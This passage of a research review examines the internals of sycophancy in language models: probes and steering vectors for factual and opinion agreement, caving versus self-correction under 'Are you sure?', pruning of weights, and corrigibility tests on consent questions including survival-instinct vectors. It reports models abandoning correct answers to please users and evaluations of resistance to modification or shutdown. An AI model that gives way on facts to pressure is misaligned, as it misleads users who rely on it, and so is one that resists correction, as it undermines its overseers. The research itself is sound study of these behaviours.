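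The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama, and steering gave a similar result. In Gemma, the steering vectors for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, their cosine similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, compared with 19 for the fact vector. The fact vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, compared with 11 for the opinion vector.

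The last two rows of the table make the Llama results harder to interpret, because a single probe trained on both kinds of agreement detected each as well as a specialised probe did. It may have combined two separate signals, or found a shared signal that the specialised probes missed because they relied on peculiarities of their own datasets. Baez and colleagues controlled for topic, length and the wording of the pushback, among other things, but acknowledge that subtle differences between the datasets probably remain.

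In Llama, using separate vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy reduced both more than using one vector. A single vector built from both kinds of example could reduce factual sycophancy to 11 per cent and opinion sycophancy to 14 per cent before too many replies became unclassifiable. Two vectors, with strengths chosen separately, reduced the rates to 9 and 7 per cent. Some of this gain may come from having two strengths to adjust instead of one.

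### Three motives for agreeing

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead of content. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure and told it to play one of four characters. One agrees out of warmth, another to win approval and a third to avoid conflict, while the fourth is a neutral baseline. For each situation, they subtracted the neutral character's activation from each of the others to remove what the situation contributed.

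Linear probes identified the character perfectly from layer 14 onward. A language model that read only the replies was right 57.8 per cent of the time when choosing among five characters, including one told not to be sycophantic. But the probes had an easier task, because the model's activations can carry information from the prompt that describes the character. When Jain and colleagues removed these descriptions and relied on different kinds of social pressure, the probes still reached 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18. However, the situations then differed in wording, and they acknowledge that this could explain the separation.

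They next asked whether the model needs these representations. For each motive, they removed 32 directions from the last token's activation at one layer and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They calculated

necessity = (change from removing the directions − change from removing random ones) / (change from erasing the layer's output − change from removing random ones)

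so that 0 means the directions matter no more than random ones, and 1 means they carry the layer's whole effect. The highest value for any motive was below 0.07. Adding directions to a neutral run worked much better, at least for approval-seeking, where eight directions recovered 98 per cent of the change in behaviour. The results for the other two motives varied too much between situations to be reliable.

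Jain and colleagues' detailed results show mostly shared attention heads, although their abstract mentions "distinct attention circuitry". Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other motives, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. The ten most important heads together accounted for at most 4.4 per cent of a layer's effect. Approval-seeking had the most compact representation despite having no specific head, so a clearly separable representation need not have a dedicated circuit. The low necessity scores are weaker evidence, because later layers can reread the character description in the system prompt after the researchers have removed it at the last token.

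### Asking about a claim and its opposite

All these studies need a way to decide whether agreement is sycophantic, which is difficult for matters of taste. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presents Llama-3-8B with an opinion and, in a separate conversation, its opposite, on 25 topics. The model agreed 90 per cent of the time when the user said that books are better than movies, and disagreed at a similar rate when the user preferred movies, so it had a stable preference for books. A test that used only the first opinion would have counted that agreement as sycophancy. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took.

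Buchan then computed a difference-in-means direction from agreement to disagreement and added it at layer 8. On sycophantic topics, where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89 per cent from its starting rate of 93. But the model also agreed less often with users who correctly said, for instance, that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. Agreement with such correct statements fell by 20 per cent overall, and by 14 per cent among those with a starting rate similar to that of the sycophantic topics. A test with only false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

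The steering direction therefore suppresses agreement in general, although it suppresses agreement about pets and drinks much more easily than agreement about facts. Buchan found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable from activations without being "writable" through them. The first half of that conclusion is uncertain because the sycophantic and factual examples were about different subjects, so the activations might differ because of the topic rather than the kind of agreement.

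The contrasts they used to build their vectors can explain why Vennemeyer and colleagues could leave genuine agreement largely intact and Buchan could not. Buchan compared agreement with disagreement, which gives the direction (1, 0) in the two-number example. This direction points equally towards sycophantic and genuine agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues placed genuine agreement among the examples without the target behaviour, which gives (1, −1).

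### Unrelated directions with similar effects

A low cosine similarity between two directions is often the main evidence that they represent different things. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) shows that such directions can still have similar effects. It compares a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers with existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Other researchers had computed the role vectors by contrasting a model playing the role with the same model acting as its usual assistant. The test used philosophical questions on which the user had stated an opinion. The score is the log-probability of the answer matching that opinion minus that of the other answer. The table shows the change in the score and, after the slash, the change in the percentage of sycophantic answers.

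| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 / −8.9 | −1.97 / −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 / −9.6 | −1.82 / −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 / −8.7 | −2.27 / −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 / −9.3 | −1.70 / −4.4 |
| Average of ten random vectors | −0.15 / +3.0 | −0.76 / −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors had 68 per cent of the sycophancy vector's effect on the score in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen, although their cosine similarity with it was always below 0.17 in absolute value. The Gemma result is more convincing, because random vectors also lowered the score in Qwen, and their effects varied so much that those of the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The Judge vector also changed few of Qwen's answers. In a small check with eight true and eight false claims, Qwen still gave the correct fact every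 time with either the Skeptic or the Judge vector applied.

Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore reduce the same behaviour, as with the cones of refusal directions. Kelkar and colleagues caution that this doesn't show whether the vectors work through different mechanisms, since later layers could turn both into the same change. The same caution applies to Llama's separate vectors for facts and opinions.

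### Being addressed

Different kinds of sycophancy could also have a common cause earlier in the model's processing. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) propose that the cause is "addressivity", a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin for the way an utterance is directed at someone. Before assistant training, a model mostly continues text. Assistant training teaches it to reply to a person and satisfy that person's preferences, which could link recognizing an addressee to sycophancy.

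The researchers used sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after assistant training, to look for features that respond to the chat format, to instructions that imply a conversation, and to first-person opinions. For the conversational instructions, for example, they paired the same text once with an instruction to reply to it and once with an instruction to continue it. They then selected the feature most active for the replies and the one most active for the continuations.

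The table shows the effect of adding each of these two features. Flips are the percentage of correct answers that the model dropped when the user objected. Validation measures how much the model affirms the feelings of people who ask whether they behaved badly.

| Model | Flips: continuation feature | Flips: no steering | Flips: reply feature | Validation: continuation feature | Validation: no steering | Validation: reply feature |
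|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before training | 61.4 | 58.0 | 56.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gemma, after training | 73.5 | 75.5 | 85.1 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Llama, before training | 29.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama, after training | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In the assistant versions, the reply feature increased both kinds of sycophancy and the continuation feature reduced them. The researchers report that the effect occurs only after assistant training. The validation scores support this, but in Llama before assistant training, the continuation feature cut flips by 18 points, more than in either assistant version. Both versions of each model could recognise who was being addressed, so assistant training seems to strengthen the link between this ability and sycophancy rather than create the ability.

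The researchers also trained a model with the name "John" in place of the usual "user" label. It was about as sycophantic towards names it had not seen in training as it was towards "John", which suggests that having an addressee matters more than who the addressee is. Behaviours with separate representations may therefore depend partly on the same earlier signal. If so, steering that signal would change them together, even if a developer could also steer each one separately.

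### How much depends on the dataset and the model

The clearest evidence that models differ comes from Baez and colleagues, who applied one procedure to Gemma and Llama and got opposite results. The data were not identical, though, because each model wrote its own final replies, and the two may have used different words when giving in. Kelkar and colleagues found a sharper difference with vectors for two more roles, Scientist and Contrarian. Steering towards these roles made Gemma less sycophantic, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered *away* from them. Buchan's steering method hardly worked in Mistral-7B, where it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics only from 96 to 85 per cent.

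Steering against sycophancy can also make a model worse if the prompt produces little sycophancy. In the main experiment, Buchan told Llama to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, Llama agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5 per cent of the time before any steering. But steering with the direction computed from the casual prompt still lowered its agreement with correct statements from 100 to 70 per cent.

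Even within one model, agreement with users can look like one representation or several depending on which token is measured. In Llama-3.3-70B, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared directions computed from arithmetic with directions computed from general facts. The cosine similarity was 0.68 at the last token of the reply, which suggests a shared representation, but −0.12 two tokens earlier.

There is therefore little support for a single "deference direction" that holds across datasets and models. The most consistent result is that praise is separate from agreement, while the relation between false agreement, true agreement and agreement with opinions changes with the contrast, the layer and the model. Jain and colleagues included appeals to authority among their kinds of social pressure, but none of these experiments varied only the speaker's rank while keeping the claim the same, so they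 provide little evidence about trust in experts. The steering experiments covered only models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. To separate the effects of the dataset and the model, researchers would need to compute all these directions in the same set of models and test each on the same prompts, including some in which the user's claim is right.

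## Accepting a correction or giving way to pressure

When a pupil's mother asks an AI tutor "Are you sure?" and it changes its answer, it may be correcting a mistake or giving way to pressure. Someone who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which from the conversation, so researchers have looked for a difference inside the model. If the same internal state causes both, a developer who suppresses it to stop the model giving way will also make the model harder to correct.

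*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets two requirements for good behaviour. Pressure independence means that the model's answer stays the same when someone adds a bare assertion of authority to the prompt. Evidence responsiveness means that the answer follows the evidence in the prompt. A model that never changes its answer meets the first requirement but fails the second. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) adds that a change should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right, because a credible source can be mistaken and an unsupported claim can be true.

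The question "Are you sure?" contains no evidence that an answer is wrong, so a model that corrects itself after this challenge has to find the error on its own. Accepting an expert's correction is a different task, and a finding about one may not hold for the other. Both tasks concern answers to questions, not changes to a model's goals.

### A direction that fails on new questions

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) searched Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B for a signal of caving to pressure. The models answered trivia questions and then received one of four scripted challenges: bare doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a report that everyone else disagrees. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8 per cent of cases and Llama in 43.1 per cent. When the first answer was wrong, Qwen corrected it in only 12.5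 per cent of cases and Llama in 14.0 per cent.

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second reply. Many questions had at least one challenge that made the model switch its answer and one that didn't. For each of these questions, they subtracted the average activation when the model didn't switch from the average when it did, then averaged the differences over questions to get a direction. Comparing conversations about the same question prevents the direction from reflecting the question's topic.

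In a pilot with Qwen, overfitting produced an AUROC of 0.81 for this direction on the 52 conversations that the researchers had fitted it to. Each activation has 1,536 numbers and the pilot had only 26 conversations of each kind, so every conversation noticeably influenced its own group's average. The direction therefore reflected accidental features of these conversations, and it would have separated them fairly well even with meaningless labels. The AUROC was also suspiciously high at every layer. At the chosen layer, it fell from 0.79 to 0.62 as the sample grew to 355 conversations.

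Aamir and Bin Adil used four safeguards against this error:

- They held out whole questions, fitting the direction without them and scoring it on all the conversations about them. Holding out single conversations isn't enough, because conversations about one question share most of their text.
- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce. The real score had to exceed the average shuffled score by two standard deviations.
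- They ran the same procedure on a control direction that should exist, one that separates prompts with a challenge from prompts without one.
- They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70.

The table gives the AUROC for the full sample.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions used for fitting and scoring | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
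| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control direction, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Neither model's score came near 0.70, and Llama's was no better than shuffled labels could produce. Qwen's was slightly above the shuffled-label threshold, but the wording of the challenges could explain that. Qwen gave way most often when the user only expressed doubt, and the published counts imply that a classifier given only the user's choice of challenge would have an AUROC of about 0.56. The shuffled-label threshold doesn't rule this out, because shuffling also breaks the link between wording and outcome.

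The perfect control score shows that the procedure can find a very strong signal. But a challenge adds a whole turn to the prompt, which almost any method would detect, so this control provides little evidence that the procedure can find weaker signals. The researchers estimate that an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have been well above the shuffled thresholds.

The result covers only two very small models, one position in the text and one linear method, so a signal for caving could still exist in individual attention heads, in several dimensions together, or in larger models. The test was also harder than some earlier ones because it required predicting whether the model would cave. The probes of Baez and colleagues read activations after the model had written its final reply, so they could detect that it had already given way. Aamir and Bin Adil ran no causal test because they had planned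 to ablate the direction only if it passed the 0.70 threshold, which it did not.

### Room to reason

If the model settles its answer while writing the reply, the length of the reply should affect that answer. Lee (2026) tested this in *Room to Reconsider* with three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2 7B, none larger than 8 billion parameters. After each multiple-choice answer, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply within a set length limit, and Lee read its final answer from the probabilities of the four letters. The first two result columns are percentages and the last is in percentage points.

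| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Correct answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |
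| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9 | 27.3 | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |

Longer replies greatly increased self-correction in the Qwen models and had much less effect on caving. Guessing can't explain the Qwen results, because a model that replaced every wrong answer with one of the other three options at random would correct only a third of them.

Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of correct first answers, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of correct answers that it drops, then

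change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

On MMLU with long replies, Qwen3-4B starts with an accuracy (a) of 0.66, corrects a share (c) of 0.432 of its wrong answers and abandons a share (k) of 0.136 of its right ones. Corrections add 0.34 × 0.432 = 0.147 to accuracy and caving removes 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.090, a net gain of about 5.7 points. The two effects balance when a equals c / (c + k), which is 0.76 here, so a model with these rates would lose accuracy on any test where it starts above 76 per cent.

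The same formula gives a break-even point of only 23 to 25 per cent for the two models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested. These models initially answered about half of the trivia questions correctly, so challenging them did more harm than good. They were also smaller, and they had to recall names and facts without options to choose from, a task in which reasoning helps less.

A larger commercial model shows a similar link between reasoning and correction. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers under pressure far more often than right ones, with a gap of 51 percentage points when the user sounded fairly confident. Under four of six politely worded challenges, the share of replies with visible calculations rose from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. When the user sounded certain,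 the model showed calculations in only 43 per cent of replies and was much more likely to change its answer without showing any.

Reasoning doesn't completely stop models from giving way to pressure, though. Even when it wrote long replies, Qwen3-4B dropped 11.3 per cent of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 0.9.

### Does one signal predict both changes?

Caving and self-correction could both come from a general tendency to change answers. To test this, Lee trained probes on activations recorded after the challenge but before the reply. The training examples were all questions the model had first answered wrongly, labelled by whether it then corrected itself. Lee then tested whether these probes, without retraining, could predict caving on questions the model had first answered correctly.

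When replies were short, they could, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69 across layers in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2 7B. They also improved predictions based on the model's confidence in its first answer. With 1,024-token replies, they did not improve those predictions at any layer. Lee concludes that when a model has room to reason, caving and self-correction differ in both its behaviour and its representations.

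The claim about representations goes too far. The activations come from before the reply, so the limit on the reply's length cannot affect them. The conversations differ in how they end. A tendency to change the answer can be read from these activations, and it helps predict the outcome when the model has little room to reason but not when it has more. Caving and self-correction might still share a signal that develops during the reasoning, which Lee did not examine.

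Lee then tried to suppress caving by steering. Adding a direction at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B cut caving from 6.1 per cent to zero but also cut self-correction from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Buchan had similarly found that steering against sycophancy reduced agreement with users who were right. But to save computing time, Lee made the model answer without reasoning, which is when a single tendency is most likely to govern both changes. The result doesn't show whether steering can reduce caving without reducing self-correction when the model can write a full reply. In the one steering test with free replies, on OLMo-2 7B with a limit of 256 tokens, the steering direction did no better than a random one.

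Steering only when the first answer is right would avoid the loss of self-correction, but it requires a way to tell which answers are right. With perfect knowledge of this, the method would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after the challenge by 6.9 points, but it gained at most 0.4 points when it relied on a classifier that predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81.

Lee had first compared the two changes by computing a difference-in-means direction for each, and found a cosine similarity of 0.785. Shuffled labels gave similarities of 0.6 to 0.9, so this was not strong evidence for a shared mechanism. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the averages of almost any two groups tend to differ along the same few directions. Lee withdrew the measurement and relied on the probes, whose chance score is 0.5 however the activations are distributed.

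*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It compares how a user's unsupported suggestion of a wrong answer and a reference note supporting the right one affect four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each kind of message, the researchers computed a direction, which is the average change in activations relative to a conversation with no second message. The two directions had cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84, which the researchers interpret as a sign of shared mechanisms. However, both directions also include the effect of receiving any second message. Aamir and Bin Adil found similar cosines, 0.64 to 0.88, between directions for the presence of each of their four challenges, and they attribute much of this similarity to the length and format of the prompts.

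Ma and colleagues' training experiments are more informative. They show that training a model to resist pressure often makes it worse at learning from evidence, but doesn't have to. On a fact-checking dataset, this training reduced caving by 32.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model also used reference notes to correct its wrong answers 53.7 points less often. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced caving by 41.9 points and raised correction by 9.6 points. Training for both goals together improved both on three of the four datasets.

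### Updating on claims from any source

Revising an answer when new information appears in the prompt is useful. Shapira and colleagues propose that in factual sycophancy a model does this too much, giving the user's claim more weight than it deserves. The more common explanation is that the model is seeking the user's approval.

They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to four recent commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each prompt included a claim that the most plausible wrong answer was correct, attributed to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20, 50 or 90 per cent). When the user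 and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. If they changed answers only to please the user, they should do the opposite. The user still had more influence than an acquaintance with no credentials.

In a separate test, half of the claims were right, so some changes improved the answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted answers from credible sources only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy may therefore be a general reluctance to change its answer.

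Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, provide a way to separate these possibilities. They measure how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-probability, before and after the suggestion:

push = lead before − lead after

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. If two models both receive a push of 2, a model with a lead of 1 can switch but a model with a lead of 5 will not, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Opus 5 might therefore weigh claims much as Sonnet 5 does but start with larger leads. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they also gave individual models system prompts against sycophancy. These prompts mentioned only the user, but they made the models follow both the user and credible sources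 less, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87.

Some of this influence may come from an answer simply appearing in the prompt, rather than from the model weighing evidence. In Yao and colleagues' tests on open models, the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repeating a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone changed 91.6 per cent of answers in one experiment, compared with 51.3 per cent for a single named speaker.

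### Removing a thousand weights

To find out whether sycophancy and useful updating share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues intervened on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which the model gave way to an unsupported user. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ, the negative log-probability of the sycophantic reply:

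estimated change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive value means the reply becomes less likely without this weight. The researchers protected the weights most important for ordinary questions and instructions, then set 1,000 of the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, roughly one weight in ten million.

On new questions, the rate at which Llama gave way fell from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent, and Qwen's fell from 51.3 to 29.4. Removing random weights of similar size hardly changed either rate. Scores on general tests mostly changed little, although Qwen's MMLU score fell from 67.9 to 64.3. The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost their general ability to use context.

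The researchers selected the weights without using any claims from reliable sources, but removing those weights also reduced the influence of such claims. The table shows how far each kind of claim moved the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), in the direction the claim supported.

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User states a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
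| Reliable source states a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| Reliable source states the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User doubts a correct answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |
| Reliable source doubts a wrong answer | 1.84 | 1.57 | 17.20 | 11.29 |

The intervention reduced useful updating in Llama proportionally more than it reduced sycophancy. The influence of a reliable source with the right answer fell by more than half, while that of a user with a wrong answer fell by about a third. In Qwen, sycophancy fell proportionally more. Doubts that didn't suggest another answer kept most of their influence in Llama, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that this model uses largely different attention heads to process stated opinions and "Are you sure?"

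Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection with examples that showed updating from reliable sources and contained no claims from users. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 38.8 per cent were also in the sycophancy set in Llama, and 30.2 per cent in Qwen. When they selected weights for sycophancy several times from different samples, the overlap was about 85 per cent in Llama and 70 per cent in Qwen. Weights selected for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy set by about 1 per cent.

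This is good evidence that the behaviours share some weights. The overlap was less than half as large as that between repeated selections, so other weights may matter mainly to one behaviour. It is less clear what the shared weights do. The fact-recall questions had no answer options or claims, so the shared weights might just carry an option mentioned in the prompt through to the answer. Selecting weights with prompts that mention an option without endorsing it would test this. Pruning had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on validating users' feelings, which is further evidence that these have other mechanisms.

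### Excess updating or approval-seeking?

One version of the approval account is that a model gives way because it expects the user to see its answer and be pleased. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the four commercial models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong claim had about the same influence in both conditions. The models had understood the instructions, since they answered questions about them correctly and used them in a separate task where the audience affected their score. But in both conditions the prompt also said that only factual correctness counted, which may have removed any reason to please the user.

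The account can also mean that training rewarded agreement until it became a habit. Such a habit could persist when nobody is watching, so the audience experiment can't rule it out, and evidence about training is more relevant. Assistant training usually starts with fine-tuning on example conversations and often adds preference training, which favours the kinds of replies that people rate highly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open families of models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the ratings favour validating replies only slightly on average, and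 often in cases where agreement is appropriate.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest that neither account is complete. Models trained only to predict text ranked sources much as their assistant versions did, with a professor above an unreliable stranger. This supports excess updating, since these models had not been trained for approval. But when a user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, while every assistant version gave way more often.

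The sentence "I think the answer is B" also had a much larger effect when it came after the model had answered. It changed 61 to 100 per cent of the assistant models' correct answers in that position, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when it came before the question. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this behaviour compliance, because a firmly held answer should be harder to overturn if a model is weighing the claim as evidence. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

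Excess updating thus better explains the effect of claims that are in the prompt from the start, while giving way in conversation looks more like a habit learned in assistant training. If users in the training conversations object mainly when the assistant has made a mistake, a model could learn that an objection usually means its answer is wrong, and give way for that reason rather than from a desire for approval.

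The experiments differ in two ways that may explain why Lee's results seem to conflict with a shared mechanism. First, Shapira and colleagues told the commercial models to return only an option letter, which left no room for written reasoning, and Lee found signs of a common tendency under that kind of restriction. Second, Shapira and colleagues' reliable sources supplied a claim to accept, whereas Lee's models had to work out the correction themselves. A model could use the same weights to accept claims from users and experts and still check an answer with its own reasoning. If so, when allowed to write full replies, Shapira and colleagues' pruned models should accept fewer corrections from experts than the unpruned ones, but find their own mistakes about as often after "Are you sure?"

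## Accepting changes to goals, oversight and shutdown

The tutor can switch its answer from tungsten to rhenium and back without changing its goal, but retraining it to give hints instead of answers does change its goal. Corrigibility concerns changes to goals, as well as shutdown. Whether a tutor should give hints can't be looked up like a melting point, so much depends on who has the right to decide. A corrigible tutor would accept retraining by the school and refuse it from a pupil. It could also keep answering "tungsten" under any amount of pressure, because giving in on facts is a separate behaviour.

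### What a consent question measures

Several searches for corrigibility inside models start from multiple-choice questions that Anthropic published in 2022, some written by people and others by language models. In one, somebody proposes to make the model use more slang and less formal language, and asks "Do you consent to this change?" Option A is "Yes, I consent to this change" and option B is "No, I don't consent to this change". To get a direction, researchers run each question twice, once with each letter filled in as the answer, subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over many questions.

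The letter itself is one thing that such a difference contains. Let L be the effect of having written A rather than B, and c everything else that distinguishes the two answers. If the corrigible answer is A in a share p of the questions, and L is the same in all of them, the average difference is

(2p − 1)L + (average of c)

When p is 0.5, the letter's contribution cancels, and when p is 0.6, a fifth of it remains. Shuffling the options therefore solves this problem, but not the problem of wording. The corrigible answer to a consent question is "Yes" whichever letter it has, so c includes the difference between agreeing and objecting. Researchers could separate corrigibility from agreement by adding questions such as "Would you resist this change?", to which the corrigible answer is "No".

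Even a direction that passed this check might encode only a stated attitude. The question is about a hypothetical change, and a model could consent in its answer but still write useless training examples when the school asked for its help. The question also leaves "we" undefined. A direction for corrigibility as defined here should depend on who is making the change, because a model that consented to anyone's changes would be easy to hijack.

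### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) turned these pairs into a steering method that later studies often use as a starting point. They took the average difference at the answer letter and added it at every position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility and "survival instinct", in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2.

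The table gives results for the larger model on 50 new questions per behaviour. Each figure is the average probability the model assigned to the answer matching the behaviour.

| Behaviour | System prompt | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | None | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Corrigibility | Encourages it | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Corrigibility | Discourages it | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
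| Survival instinct | None | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Survival instinct | Encourages it | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | Discourages it | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

For corrigibility, the vector did about as well as a system prompt, and the two together did better than either alone. But adding the vector made little difference when the model was prompted to resist changes. The survival figures are hard to interpret because the system prompt listed as encouraging survival instinct describes a model that is happy to be turned off. So a high score may mean the model accepts shutdown.

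The corrigibility vector also worked on free-text answers, which have no option letters, so it must represent more than a choice of letter. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's answers on a ten-point scale, and adding the vector raised the average from 2.82 to 4.70. Fine-tuning alone on the same questions raised it to 6.49, and combining the two raised it to 7.28. General ability hardly changed.

Panickssery and colleagues also computed vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had learned only to continue text, and used them to steer the chat version. Much of the effect carried over, especially in layers 10 to 15. The base model was never trained as an assistant whose goals a developer might change, so these vectors more likely encode what a consenting answer looks like than a willingness to be modified.

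### Examples pushed the wrong way

An average can hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied the same method to 36 of the question sets, including one on corrigibility, in Llama 2 7B. For each test question they measured how far the matching answer's score led the other answer's score, before and after steering:

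effect = (lead with steering) − (lead without steering)

Across all the sets, steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3 per cent in the most reliable set to 50 per cent in the least. At 50 per cent, the vector is as likely to lower the probability of the desired answer as to raise it, although lowering it doesn't always change the model's answer.

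Agreement among the individual differences best separated the reliable sets from the others. Suppose two questions give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with their average, so it describes neither question well. Braun and colleagues found that sets with higher agreement produced vectors that had larger effects and pushed fewer questions the wrong way. The vectors also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering direction.

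Agreement among the differences is a useful warning sign because researchers can compute it before steering, but it doesn't show what the differences have in common. If every corrigible answer begins with some form of "yes", the differences could line up for that reason, and the vector would then very reliably steer the model toward consenting language.

Changing the prompts used to build the vectors didn't solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, some of which included instructions to be corrigible or five worked examples before the question. Vectors from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they performed about equally well on average and tended to fail on the same question sets.

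Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, connects this with earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who compared Llama 2 7B with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Behaviours easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other. Part of the unreliability came from the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as A over B, even when the training data were balanced. Braun attributes the unreliability to the method itself, because adding one fixed vector is too simple an operation for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly.

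### Removing noise from the vector

If the differences disagree because each question contributes irrelevant features, removing those features should help. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tested this idea. They ran the activations for both kinds of answer through a sparse autoencoder and gave each feature the score

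s = |average for corrigible answers − average for other answers| / (sum of the two variances)

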